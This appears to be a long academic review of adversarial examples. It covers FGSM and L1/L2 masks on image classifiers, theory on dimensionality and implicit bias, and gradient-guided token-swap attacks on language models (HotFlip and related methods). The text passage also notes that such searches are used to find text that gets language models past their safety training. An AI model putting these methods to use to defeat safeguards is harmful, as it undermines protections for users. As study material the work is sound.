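Croce and Hein derived the best first-order mask when both limits apply. Their method ranks the pixel values by the size of their gradient entries, then pushes the top one all the way to 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its entry. It repeats this down the ranking until the budget runs out, so the last value may move only part of the way. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected number of changed values is more than twice the budget, so an L1 budget of 12 would change, on average, over 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. This result partly justifies some earlier L1 attacks, which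 changed several of the values with the largest gradient entries at once because changing one at a time was slow.

Those earlier attacks also shrank the mask to fit the L1 limit and then clipped it. Croce and Hein proved that these two steps can leave part of the permitted region out of reach, and replaced them with an exact calculation that takes about the same time. Using a stronger attack that also adapts its step size and the number of pixels it changes, they showed that earlier work had overestimated how robust models were to L1 noise.

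### Rounding to whole grey levels

An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so a mask that works in 32-bit arithmetic may no longer work after the attacker saves the picture. Rounding has little effect on sign masks. At a budget of 8/255, every unclipped pixel moves by exactly 8 grey levels, so rounding changes nothing. A budget of 0.1 equals 25.5 levels, and rounding up to 26 would exceed it, so a careful attacker would use 25.

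L2 masks often contain fractions of a grey level, which are rounded when the picture is saved in whole levels. Spread over a CIFAR-10 picture, an L2 budget of 0.5 gives a typical change of 2.3 grey levels per value, so much of the mask survives rounding. For a picture 224 pixels on a side, the same budget gives about 0.33 of a level. Changes smaller than half a level round to zero, so only entries well above the typical size would remain. To test whether the attack would work on a saved file, a tester should round the altered picture before giving it to the model.

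### Aiming for a chosen class

A targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen label, so it subtracts the sign mask instead of adding it. Ciosek and colleagues write the targeted step with a plus sign because they differentiate a score for the target label, which the attack should raise. Both versions are common and easy to mix up. An untargeted attack with the wrong sign lowers the loss, which makes the model look perfectly robust.

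With two classes, a step away from the correct label gives the same sign mask as a step toward the other label, but with three classes the two masks can differ a lot. The earlier classifier gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, where the first class is correct. An untargeted step pushes the three logits with weights of −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so it pushes mostly toward the second class. A step that targets the third class uses weights of −0.67, −0.24 and 0.91. It pushes the second class down because a higher logit there would lower the target's probability.

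### The fast gradient sign method in 2014

The sign mask for an L-infinity budget is FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by treating the loss as linear around the picture, and used it to support their view that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. In their best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after they altered it with a budget of 0.007. The mask changed each pixel value by about one grey level, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, because 0.007 corresponds to one level on the real-number scale GoogLeNet uses.

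They also measured error rates on whole test sets. Two of their models were maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Model and data | Budget | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

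The confidence column gives the average probability the model assigned to its wrong labels. On MNIST, the maxout network was fooled slightly less often than the simple classifier, but it was much more confident when it failed, so a system that accepted only confident answers would have accepted most of these errors. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to pictures preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, not to values on the 0-to-1 scale, so the mask moved each value by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

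A fourth experiment used logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of those altered by FGSM with a budget of 0.25. As in the four-pixel model, the sign mask is exactly the most damaging mask within the L-infinity limit, so the 99% error rate does not depend on an approximation. The gradient is always a multiple of the weights, so every 3 gets the same mask and every 7 gets its reverse.

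Modern libraries make the experiment easy to repeat. In Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial, FGSM reduces a small convolutional network's accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test digits as follows:

| Budget | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 16.5% |

The noise becomes noticeable at about 0.15 and is obvious at 0.3, though people can still read the digits. Raising the noise limit from 0 to 0.05 lowers the network's accuracy by about 2 points, while raising it from 0.15 to 0.2 lowers accuracy by 22, so a test at one small limit would mislead. At 0.25 the error rate is 67.5%, well below either of the 2014 figures for MNIST. This doesn't show that the newer model is more robust, because the networks differ and Inkawhich's code clips the altered digits, while the 2014 formula does not mention clipping.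 An attacker can also usually do more damage by repeating the step.

### Why text needs a different approach

A language model looks up each token's embedding in a table. Backpropagation can compute the input gradient for these embeddings, with one entry for each number in each embedding. A 71-word review with 128 numbers per word therefore has 9,088 entries. The attacker can turn them into a mask as before, but adding the mask usually produces embeddings that don't correspond to any text. Suppose a word's embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient there is (0.5, −1). An L2 mask of size 0.1 moves the embedding to about (1.045, −0.089), which probably isn't the embedding of any word in the table.

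Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, added rescaled-gradient masks to word embeddings during training to make a classifier generalise better. They did not present the method as a defence against attackers, because a perturbed embedding "does not map to any word". They also had to normalise the embeddings. Unlike pixels, which have a fixed range, embeddings could otherwise grow during training until a mask of fixed size made no difference.

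An attacker who can only submit text has to replace whole tokens. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) described an early method in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They took the signs of the gradient at a chosen word, then searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding, minus the original word's embedding, had the most similar signs. Changing about 9 words per review, out of an average of 71, made a sentiment classifier misjudge all 2,000 reviews it had trained on. The new word did not have to mean the same as the old one.

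*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient more directly, by estimating the effect of every possible swap. Looking up a token in the embedding table is equivalent to multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place. The loss therefore has a derivative for every token in the vocabulary at every position, including tokens that aren't at that position. The estimated rise in loss from replacing token a with token b is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a. This equals the dot product of the gradient at that position and the difference between the two embeddings (b minus a).

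Continuing the example, take three candidates to replace the word at (1, 0):

| Candidate's embedding | Difference from (1, 0) | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −1.0 |
| (4, 0) | (3, 0) | 1.5 |

The third candidate ranks first, but it is also the furthest from the original word. The gradient describes the loss only near that word, so the estimate for this candidate is the least reliable. An attacker who changes pixels can always shrink the mask until the first-order estimate becomes accurate, but token swaps have fixed sizes, and most of them are large.

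The gradient is a fast way to compare token swaps. A text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about five million possible single swaps. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of all of them, while testing them directly would take a forward pass for each.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that reads news articles one character at a time. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the predicted topic of an article from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. A search that changed up to 10% of an article's characters, recomputing the gradient after each change, fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

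Fooling the model by replacing whole words was much harder. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer, so it does not count as fooling the model. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words. Under these rules they found adversarial examples for only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

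### How well the gradient ranks swaps

Recent studies suggest that the gradient is useful for listing promising swaps but unreliable for choosing the best one. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly chose up to 30% of the positions in each of 300 passages. At each position, they tested the 50 swaps with the highest gradient estimates and kept the best one if it raised the loss. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the average loss per token rose from 3.92 to 11.03, while random tokens at the same positions raised it only to 8.52. In the other five models, three larger versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, gradient-guided swaps raised the loss by 1.2 to 2.3 more than random tokens did.

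However, the random comparison used one untested token at each position, while the attack could choose the best of 50, so some of the difference must come from the testing. A second experiment by Chan and colleagues gives an idea of how much. With 100 candidates at each position, the loss was 11.65. With only the gradient's first choice, it was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. Those last two figures are not strictly comparable, because the attack skips swaps that fail to raise the loss, so the two runs may have changed different positions. Testing 50 random tokens at each position would show more clearly what the gradient adds.

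Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined how well the gradient ranks token swaps. They were searching for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to find out what the feature represents. Among swaps drawn from the gradient's top 1,024, those near the top of the list were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but the ones that did help accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The gradient also missed good swaps. Among tokens to which the language model assigned high probability in context, many improvements had middling gradient ranks, and some, mostly punctuation and formatting, were close to last. Some features respond to a single token, which makes the goal of these searches unusually narrow, so the ranking may work better for an ordinary loss.

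Other searches also use the gradient's ranking as a shortlist. They test candidates before accepting any, so the shortlist doesn't need to be very accurate. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes a search that starts from real text and makes it harder for translation systems. It shortlists the 200 swaps that rank highest by gradient, samples from them and tests the results. One version adds a second phase to restore fluency, since text can become hard to translate just by turning into nonsense. Researchers have also used gradient-guided searches to find text that gets language models to bypass their safety training.

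## Predicting the damage: why many tiny changes add up

Multiplying the budget by the right norm of the input gradient predicts how much a mask will raise the loss. The same calculation on the model's score predicts whether the label will flip. The four-pixel model has a score of 0.5, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 8, so a mask with an L-infinity budget of ε can lower the score by 8ε. The label flips once ε exceeds 0.5/8, or 0.0625. For a deep network, this division gives only an estimate, because the gradient changes as the input changes. Still, a model is easy to fool when its score is small compared with the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

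### Many small weights, one large sum

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to show how that sum grows with the number of inputs. Suppose the model has n inputs and weights with an average absolute size of m. A mask that moves every input by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the score by ε × m × n. The effect grows in proportion to n, while the mask's L-infinity size stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures, because the model responds to whatever pattern matches its weights, even if other patterns in the picture are much stronger.

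Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth rate, because m shrinks as n grows. A neuron with more inputs sums more terms, so developers start it with smaller weights to keep its output on the same scale. The standard rule makes the variance of the weights inversely proportional to the number of inputs. A typical weight then shrinks as 1/√n, so m × n grows as √n instead of n.

Take a single neuron whose weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The average absolute weight is √(2/πn), or about 0.8/√n, so a mask aligned with the weights shifts the output by ε√(2n/π). With ε at 1/255, one grey level, the numbers are:

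| Inputs | Average absolute weight | Shift from aligned mask | Typical shift from random signs | Budget needed to cancel an output of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.028 | 0.09 | 0.004 | 5.7 grey levels |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.014 | 0.17 | 0.004 | 2.9 grey levels |
| 150,528 (224 × 224, colour) | 0.002 | 1.2 | 0.004 | 0.4 grey levels |

This neuron's output is typically about 0.5 if the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5. With random signs, the shift has a standard deviation of ε whatever the size of the picture. The aligned mask is therefore about 22 times as effective as a random one on an MNIST digit and about 310 times as effective on the large picture. If the weights had stayed at 0.028, as assumed in the original argument, the shift for the large picture would have been 16.8.

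The growth depends on allowing the same change per pixel at every image size. With an L2 budget fixed at 0.5, the change to each pixel would shrink as the image got larger, and the first-order damage to this neuron would not grow, because the length of its weight vector stays near 1.

### From one neuron to trained networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the square-root law also holds for untrained deep networks of fully connected or convolutional ReLU layers. A pixel affects the output along an enormous number of paths, but the standard starting weights exactly compensate for that number. The gradient of each logit therefore has the same Euclidean length whatever the picture's size, while the sum of its absolute entries grows as √n. The arrangement of the layers makes almost no difference. Smaller starting weights would not solve the problem, because the signal would fade on its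 way through a deep network and training would fail. The proof does not cover residual connections, the shortcuts around layers that many modern networks have, although the researchers expect similar behaviour there.

They then tested whether the law still holds after training. In one experiment, they trained convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using several robustness methods, each at several strengths. They compared each network's average gradient norm with the share of pictures whose label an attack could change. The results lay close to a single curve whichever method they used, so gradient size predicted vulnerability well. However, the budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 grey levels. At a budget of 8/255, the curvature of the loss can make the prediction less accurate.

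In a second experiment, the researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels on a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block. They trained a separate network for each size, with the same number of weights. The average sum of absolute gradient entries grew linearly with √n, and the networks became easier to fool, but their accuracy on clean pictures did not change. Penalising large gradients during training weakened the trend. The researchers ran a similar test on about 80,000 photographs that were originally 256 pixels on a side, which they shrank to get the smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way.

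The enlarged pictures contain no new information. A network that averaged each block of copies before classifying would be exactly as robust as one that worked on the original picture. The extra vulnerability most likely comes from sensitivity to differences between copies of the same pixel. An attacker can add such differences, but clean pictures never contain them, so the sensitivity does not affect accuracy on clean pictures.

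The trend also appears outside images. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes attacks on systems that detect network intrusions. The attacks' success rate climbed steeply as the number of input features rose from 30 to 123, although for several configurations it fell between 12 and 30 features. Adding features also gives the detector new information, so this test is less controlled than copying pixels.

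### Random networks that one step can fool

Following a large gradient may not change the label, because the gradient could change first. Several papers rule out this failure for networks with random weights. In these papers, the network has one output, whose sign gives the label, and a short step along the gradient succeeds if it changes that sign.

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one gradient step can change the sign of the output in most cases with one hidden layer. They scaled the input to a length of √n. With high probability, the output and the length of the gradient then stay roughly constant as n grows, so a step of constant length is enough to bring the output to zero. For smooth networks the curvature is only about 1/√n, so the gradient hardly changes over that distance.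 They also simulated 100 random networks, testing 100 input points on each. With one hidden layer, more than about 50 input dimensions and more than about 50 hidden neurons, a step along the gradient changed the sign every time. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but needed more input dimensions and neurons to reach 100%.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to several ReLU layers. But they also found that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the size of the input, a random network gives nearly the same output for every input, and no small change can flip the output's sign.

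Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position in the picture. Daniely proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples, but the proof gave no way to find them and allowed longer masks than necessary. Daniely and Mehalel solved both problems in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). For any fixed picture with values no larger than 1, a single gradient step of constant length changes the sign of the output with at least 95% probability. The constant depends on the architecture, but if it were 1, the mask for a picture with 150,528 values would change a typical value by 1/388, about two-thirds of a grey level. No method could do much better, because even a random linear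 classifier requires a mask of about this length.

The proof has three parts. Each holds with high probability, for constants a and C that do not depend on the picture's size:

1. The output is small. Its absolute value is at most a.
2. The gradient is large. Its length at the original picture is at least C.
3. The gradient is nearly constant nearby. Within a distance of 2a/C from the picture, it changes by at most C/3.

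Together, the second and third parts imply that the gradient's length is at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore moves the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3. The output started at most a from zero, so its sign must change. This argument follows the gradient continuously, but a slightly longer one shows that a single straight step also works.

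Most of the difficulty is in the second and third parts. For the third part, Daniely and Mehalel bound the change in the gradient by a product of three quantities. Two of them stay bounded as the picture grows, and the other depends on the largest entry of the gradient, which goes to zero because no single pixel matters much in a large picture. More pixels therefore make the network closer to linear over the distance the attack has to cover.

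The theorem requires a fixed number of layers that do not widen too much from one to the next. It also requires the activation function, which a network applies to each hidden value, to be smooth. This excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero, but not its smooth variants. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for ReLU too. A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes random weights, so it describes untrained networks. Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question whether trained networks stay linear enough to be vulnerable for the same reason.

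### The boundary-tilting objection

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) pointed out a gap in the original argument. The mask's effect on a linear model grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score it has to overcome. If the weights and pixel values are distributed as before, the ratio of effect to score stays the same.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and training a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s at each size. Fooling it on 99% of the digits required a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small digits and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so having 50 times as many pixels gave the attacker no advantage.

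This result differs from the single-neuron table because the weights relate differently to the picture. The neuron's weights are random, so its products of weight and pixel have mixed signs and mostly cancel. Its output therefore stays near 0.5 while the effect of an aligned mask grows. The digit classifier's weights look like an average 3 minus an average 7, so when the picture is a 3, most of the products push the score the same way, and the score grows as fast as the mask's effect.

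The convolutional networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues became easier to fool as the pictures got larger, so in this respect they behaved more like the random neuron than the support vector machine. This is possibly because a deep network starts with random weights, which respond to many patterns that never appear in the data. A support vector machine's weights are a weighted sum of its training pictures, so they contain little that isn't in those pictures.

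Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel in the right half about the same weight. To change the label, an attacker has to turn the black half grey and then white, which makes the picture a real member of the other class. Linearity and a large number of pixels are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

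Their own explanation is that the boundary between the classes is tilted. Pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If the boundary tilts along a direction in which they hardly vary, nearly all the pictures stay on the correct side, but the boundary ends up much closer to them. In one of their examples, the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the pictures. The distance from a typical picture to the boundary shrinks with the cosine of the angle, so the mask needed to cross it becomes about six times shorter.

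Boundary tilting is largely compatible with the gradient-size account. In the enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, copies of the same pixel are always equal, so the difference between two copies never varies in the data. A network that is sensitive to that difference has a tilted boundary, and its gradient has extra entries that have no effect on clean pictures. Tanay and Griffin refute only the stronger claim that any linear model with enough inputs is easy to fool. They attribute the strongest tilting to overfitting, which makes the effect depend on how the developers trained the model.

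### How straight is the path?

Another criticism of the linear explanation is that a deep ReLU network is linear only in pieces. Within each piece its output follows one linear formula, and the formula changes when some hidden value crosses zero. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every such change along a straight line between two pictures. They took the basic assumption of the linear explanation to be that a picture and its FGSM example lie in the same piece, and they used the algorithm to check whether this holds.

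The two pictures lay in different pieces, and the line between them crossed many others. For normally trained networks, the line towards the FGSM example crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. So the attack direction was usually less linear than a random one.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the explanation can hold without a single shared piece. The network's output can follow a nearly straight line along a path that crosses hundreds of pieces, if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. So they also compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the path, and found an average difference of more than 250%. They concluded that the gradient at the original picture describes the network poorly even over this short distance.

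A first-order step can still work when the gradient changes, because the attack depends only on the slope in the direction of the mask. Suppose a score has the gradient (1, 0) at the original picture, so the best L2 mask points along the first axis. Further along that axis, the gradient becomes (1, 2.5), a change of 250% of its original length. The slope along the first axis stays 1, so the mask has exactly the predicted effect. A real picture has thousands of directions at right angles to the mask, so the gradient can change a lot without affecting the attack.

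Earlier proofs showed that a random network is nearly linear in every direction around the picture. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) showed only that it is nearly linear along the gradient. This weaker condition let them prove that the step works for hidden layers of any width and for a broader class of activation functions. An attacker also doesn't need the prediction to be accurate. If a step is predicted to lower the score by twice what is needed to flip the label, half the predicted effect is enough.

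The measurements of Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore rule out the literal version of the linear explanation, in which the network follows a single linear formula from the picture to its adversarial example. They do not show how much the slope along the mask changed, which determines whether the attack succeeds. A direct test would divide the average slope along the mask by the slope at the start.

### High-dimensional geometry and a test at several resolutions

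Other explanations start from the space of possible pictures instead of the classifier. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that takes up at least half the space.

Pictures with n values between 0 and 1 form an n-dimensional cube. For any set that fills at least half of the cube, the share of the cube further than r from the set, in L2 distance, is at most e^(−πr²). At r = 2, that is fewer than four points in a million, whatever the number of dimensions. For any classifier, if a label covers less than half of the cube, the rest fills at least half, so almost every point with that label is within distance 2 of a differently labelled point. A mask of length 2 changes a typical value by 18 grey levels in an MNIST-sized picture, but by only 1.3 in a picture with 150,528 values.

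However, real pictures are not spread evenly over the cube, since nearly all of its points look like static. Shafahi and coauthors, in a separate 2019 paper on whether adversarial examples are inevitable, extended the argument to uneven data, but their guarantee weakens as a class becomes more densely packed. Pal and coauthors proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. Montanari and Wu point out that the geometric argument explains why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a single gradient step finds them so easily.

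Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked the assumption about the data. They fitted the tightest box around each class, aligned with the main directions in which the pictures vary, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). A larger λ means a more tightly packed class. For a set of vegetable-seed photographs, the average λ was 0.80 when the images were 32 pixels on a side and 2.91 when they were 96.

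For the 2019 theorem to give a useful guarantee at high resolution, π times the mask's mean squared change per value would have to exceed λ. Real attacks need a mean squared change of about 0.0001 or less, so the product is at most about 0.0003, while λ is roughly 0.80. The volumes are rough, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had to expand each class to at least 30,000 pictures by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. The resulting error is unlikely to close a gap of more than a thousandfold.

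Since the theorem could not tell them whether larger pictures are easier to attack, they measured it. They shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side and trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, three kinds of defence plus no defence, and three datasets. They then attacked each network with small gradient steps, looking for the smallest mask that changed each label, and recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the results were:

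| Dataset | Mean squared change at 64 pixels | At 400 pixels | Reduction | Typical change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed photographs, 15 classes | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15-fold | 6.6 to 1.7 |
| Food photographs, 30 classes | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 6-fold | 4.5 to 1.9 |
| AI-generated pictures, labelled by generator | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 23-fold | 2.2 to 0.4 |

Attacks that aimed for a chosen label needed larger masks than attacks that aimed for any wrong label, but these masks also shrank as resolution increased, and the difference in size narrowed. However, the networks for larger pictures were usually more accurate on clean pictures, so they could still give more correct answers overall when the masks were very small.

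These results go in the direction the square-root law predicts, but the size of the effect varies. Going from 64 to 400 pixels on a side multiplies √n by 6.25. If scores stayed the same, the typical change needed to fool a network should fall 6.25-fold and the mean squared change 39-fold. The most robust networks showed a smaller reduction than predicted. Among undefended networks on the food and AI-generated pictures, the reduction ranged from about 6.5-fold to 130-fold. Architecture and task clearly matter too, and the law's assumption that scores stay the same may not hold after training.

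One architecture, built on the image model CLIP, resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so its network always receives the same number of values. Yet its masks also shrank as the original pictures grew. Part of the effect may therefore come from giving the attacker more pixels to change, rather than from larger networks.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the vulnerability comes from the geometry of the data or from the networks. Tightly packed classes weaken the geometric argument but not the theorems about random networks, which hold for any fixed picture, however pictures are distributed. Those theorems could explain the vulnerability of a working classifier only if they remained roughly true after training, which changes both the weights and the gradient.

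## Why training leaves models with such gradients

Random networks start with steep input gradients. Training could flatten them, but trained networks are still easy to fool, partly because ordinary training measures the loss only at the training examples. It rewards correct, confident scores there but doesn't limit how fast the scores change nearby.

Suppose a model has two inputs and two training examples: (1, 0.01), labelled +1, and (−1, −0.01), labelled −1. Its score could be the first input or 100 times the second input. Both scores are 1 on the first example and −1 on the second, so they have the same loss, but their gradients have lengths of 1 and 100. An attacker has to move an example by 1 to flip the predicted label under the first score, but only by 0.01 under the second. Since the loss is the same, the training procedure determines which score the model learns.

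### Implicit bias

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to pick some solutions among the many that fit the data. In the two-input example, suppose a linear model starts with both weights at zero. Every update is a multiple of (1, 0.01), so the second weight stays at a hundredth of the first. The attacker then needs a mask of length 1, the longest that any linear model could require here.

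Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reviews the result that if a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves its decision boundary towards the maximum-margin one, which is as far as possible from the nearest training example in L2 distance. For linear models, this implicit bias favours robustness, at least on the training data.

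For networks with hidden layers, the margin that training tends to increase is different from the distance to the boundary. Training heads towards the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. In a linear model, smaller weights mean a more distant boundary for a given score, because the distance is the score divided by the length of the weights. In a network with hidden layers, the boundary can be close to the examples even when the weights are small.

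The theorem behind this is also limited to gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps and unlimited time. It guarantees only a KKT point, which satisfies necessary conditions for the optimum but may not be the optimum. It excludes networks with residual connections, whose implicit bias Vardi describes as poorly understood.

### Fragile networks where robust ones exist

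Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, used this theorem to prove that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. They studied two-layer ReLU networks. Each training example is a vector of d inputs with length √d, and any two examples are nearly at right angles.

It is easy to build a robust network for such data by giving each example its own hidden neuron, with a threshold that keeps the neuron off for all the other examples. Flipping a label takes a mask whose length is a fixed fraction of √d. But whenever gradient flow fits the data, it ends at a network that a much shorter mask can fool, whatever the number of hidden neurons or the starting weights. With m examples, reasonably balanced between the classes, the mask's length is proportional to √(d/m). The mask is a multiple of the difference between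 the sum of the positive examples and the sum of the negative ones. Subtracting it flips every positive example, and adding it flips every negative one.

Because of the near-right-angle condition, the theorem applies only when there are fewer examples than inputs. In experiments, the same kind of mask still flipped almost all the labels when there were far more examples than inputs. The theorem also covers only the training examples, while a tester usually cares about new ones.

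Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limits by assuming that the data form clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. The training set can then be as large as the developer likes. They proved that the same implicit bias leads the trained network to classify new examples well, even with far more weights than training examples, and lets a small mask fool it on those new examples. The mask depends only on the data distribution, so the same mask works across examples and trained networks.

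Raw photographs don't satisfy these assumptions. Their pixel values are never negative, so two photographs are usually far from being at right angles. The theorems show that training can cause fragility, but they don't measure how much of a working image classifier's fragility comes from training.

### Feature averaging

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed that each hidden neuron trained on clustered data ends up close to an average of the cluster centres in its class instead of specialising in one of them. They followed gradient descent step by step from small random weights, with the second layer fixed and the cluster centres exactly at right angles to each other.

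Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, had conjectured this outcome and compared the averaged network with one whose neurons each respond to a single centre. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, with centres of length 1. The averaged network adds up a picture's overlaps with the 50 positive centres and with the 50 negative ones, then compares the two totals. A picture at one positive centre has totals of 1 and 0. A mask that lowers its overlap with every positive centre by 0.01 and raises its overlap with every negative centre by 0.01 makes both totals 0.5. The mask's length is √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1, while the centres are 1.41 apart.

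Min and Vidal's alternative keeps the centres separate and raises each positive overlap to a power before adding. With a power of 3, the same mask has almost no effect:

| | Positive total | Negative total |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged network, clean picture | 1 | 0 |
| Averaged network, with mask | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate centres, cubed, clean picture | 1 | 0 |
| Separate centres, cubed, with mask | 0.970 | 0.00005 |

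The averaged network is now at its decision boundary, and a slightly longer mask flips the label. The network's input gradient includes all 100 centres, so many tiny changes add up across clusters, much as they do across pixels in a linear model. Cubing the overlaps makes each small one negligible. With K clusters, the averaged network fails at a mask length of about 1/√K, while the network with cubed overlaps fails at about 0.71 for any K.

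Min and Vidal (2024) proved how robust these two networks are but only conjectured that training would reach them. Their experiments supported the conjecture, and shallow networks with the new activation were also much more robust on real datasets.

Li and colleagues found another remedy, which keeps the ordinary ReLU. They trained the network to predict each example's cluster instead of just its class, then combined the cluster predictions into a class. On their clustered data, this provably restores robustness to masks with a length proportional to √d, which is the best possible. Finer labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This training requires cluster labels, which ordinary datasets rarely provide.

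### How slowly the margin improves

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, note that Min and Vidal have since proved that gradient flow reaches robust networks with the changed activation. But a proof about gradient flow does not guarantee that real training gets there in a reasonable time. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied whether it does in a case where the implicit bias is toward the most robust solution.

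Their network has a single input x and two ReLU neurons. Its score is ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂). The two training examples are x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1, so the best boundary is at 0. Once each neuron responds to only one example, the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The logarithm comes from the loss. Let u be the size of the correct score at one of the examples. Under the exponential loss, each step of size η raises u by ηe^(−u), so the increases shrink as u grows. Then e^u grows by about η per step, so after t steps u is about ln(ηt). The denominator grows at this rate, while the numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never exactly zero.

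Suppose the weights start at 3 and −1, the biases start at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The top tends to 1, and the boundary's position is about 1/(2 + ln(0.1t)) once t is large. Working through the updates gives:

| Training steps | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary's distance from 0 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.137 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.037 |

The boundary starts in the best place because the biases are zero. Training pushes it away because the starting weights are unequal, and then it slowly moves back. Halving the error from 0.074 to 0.037 requires squaring the number of steps, from a million to a trillion. Getting within 0.01 of the best place would take about 4 × 10⁴³ steps. This case is not rare, since the numerator of the fraction settled at 1 or more in about 10% of the runs that learned both examples.

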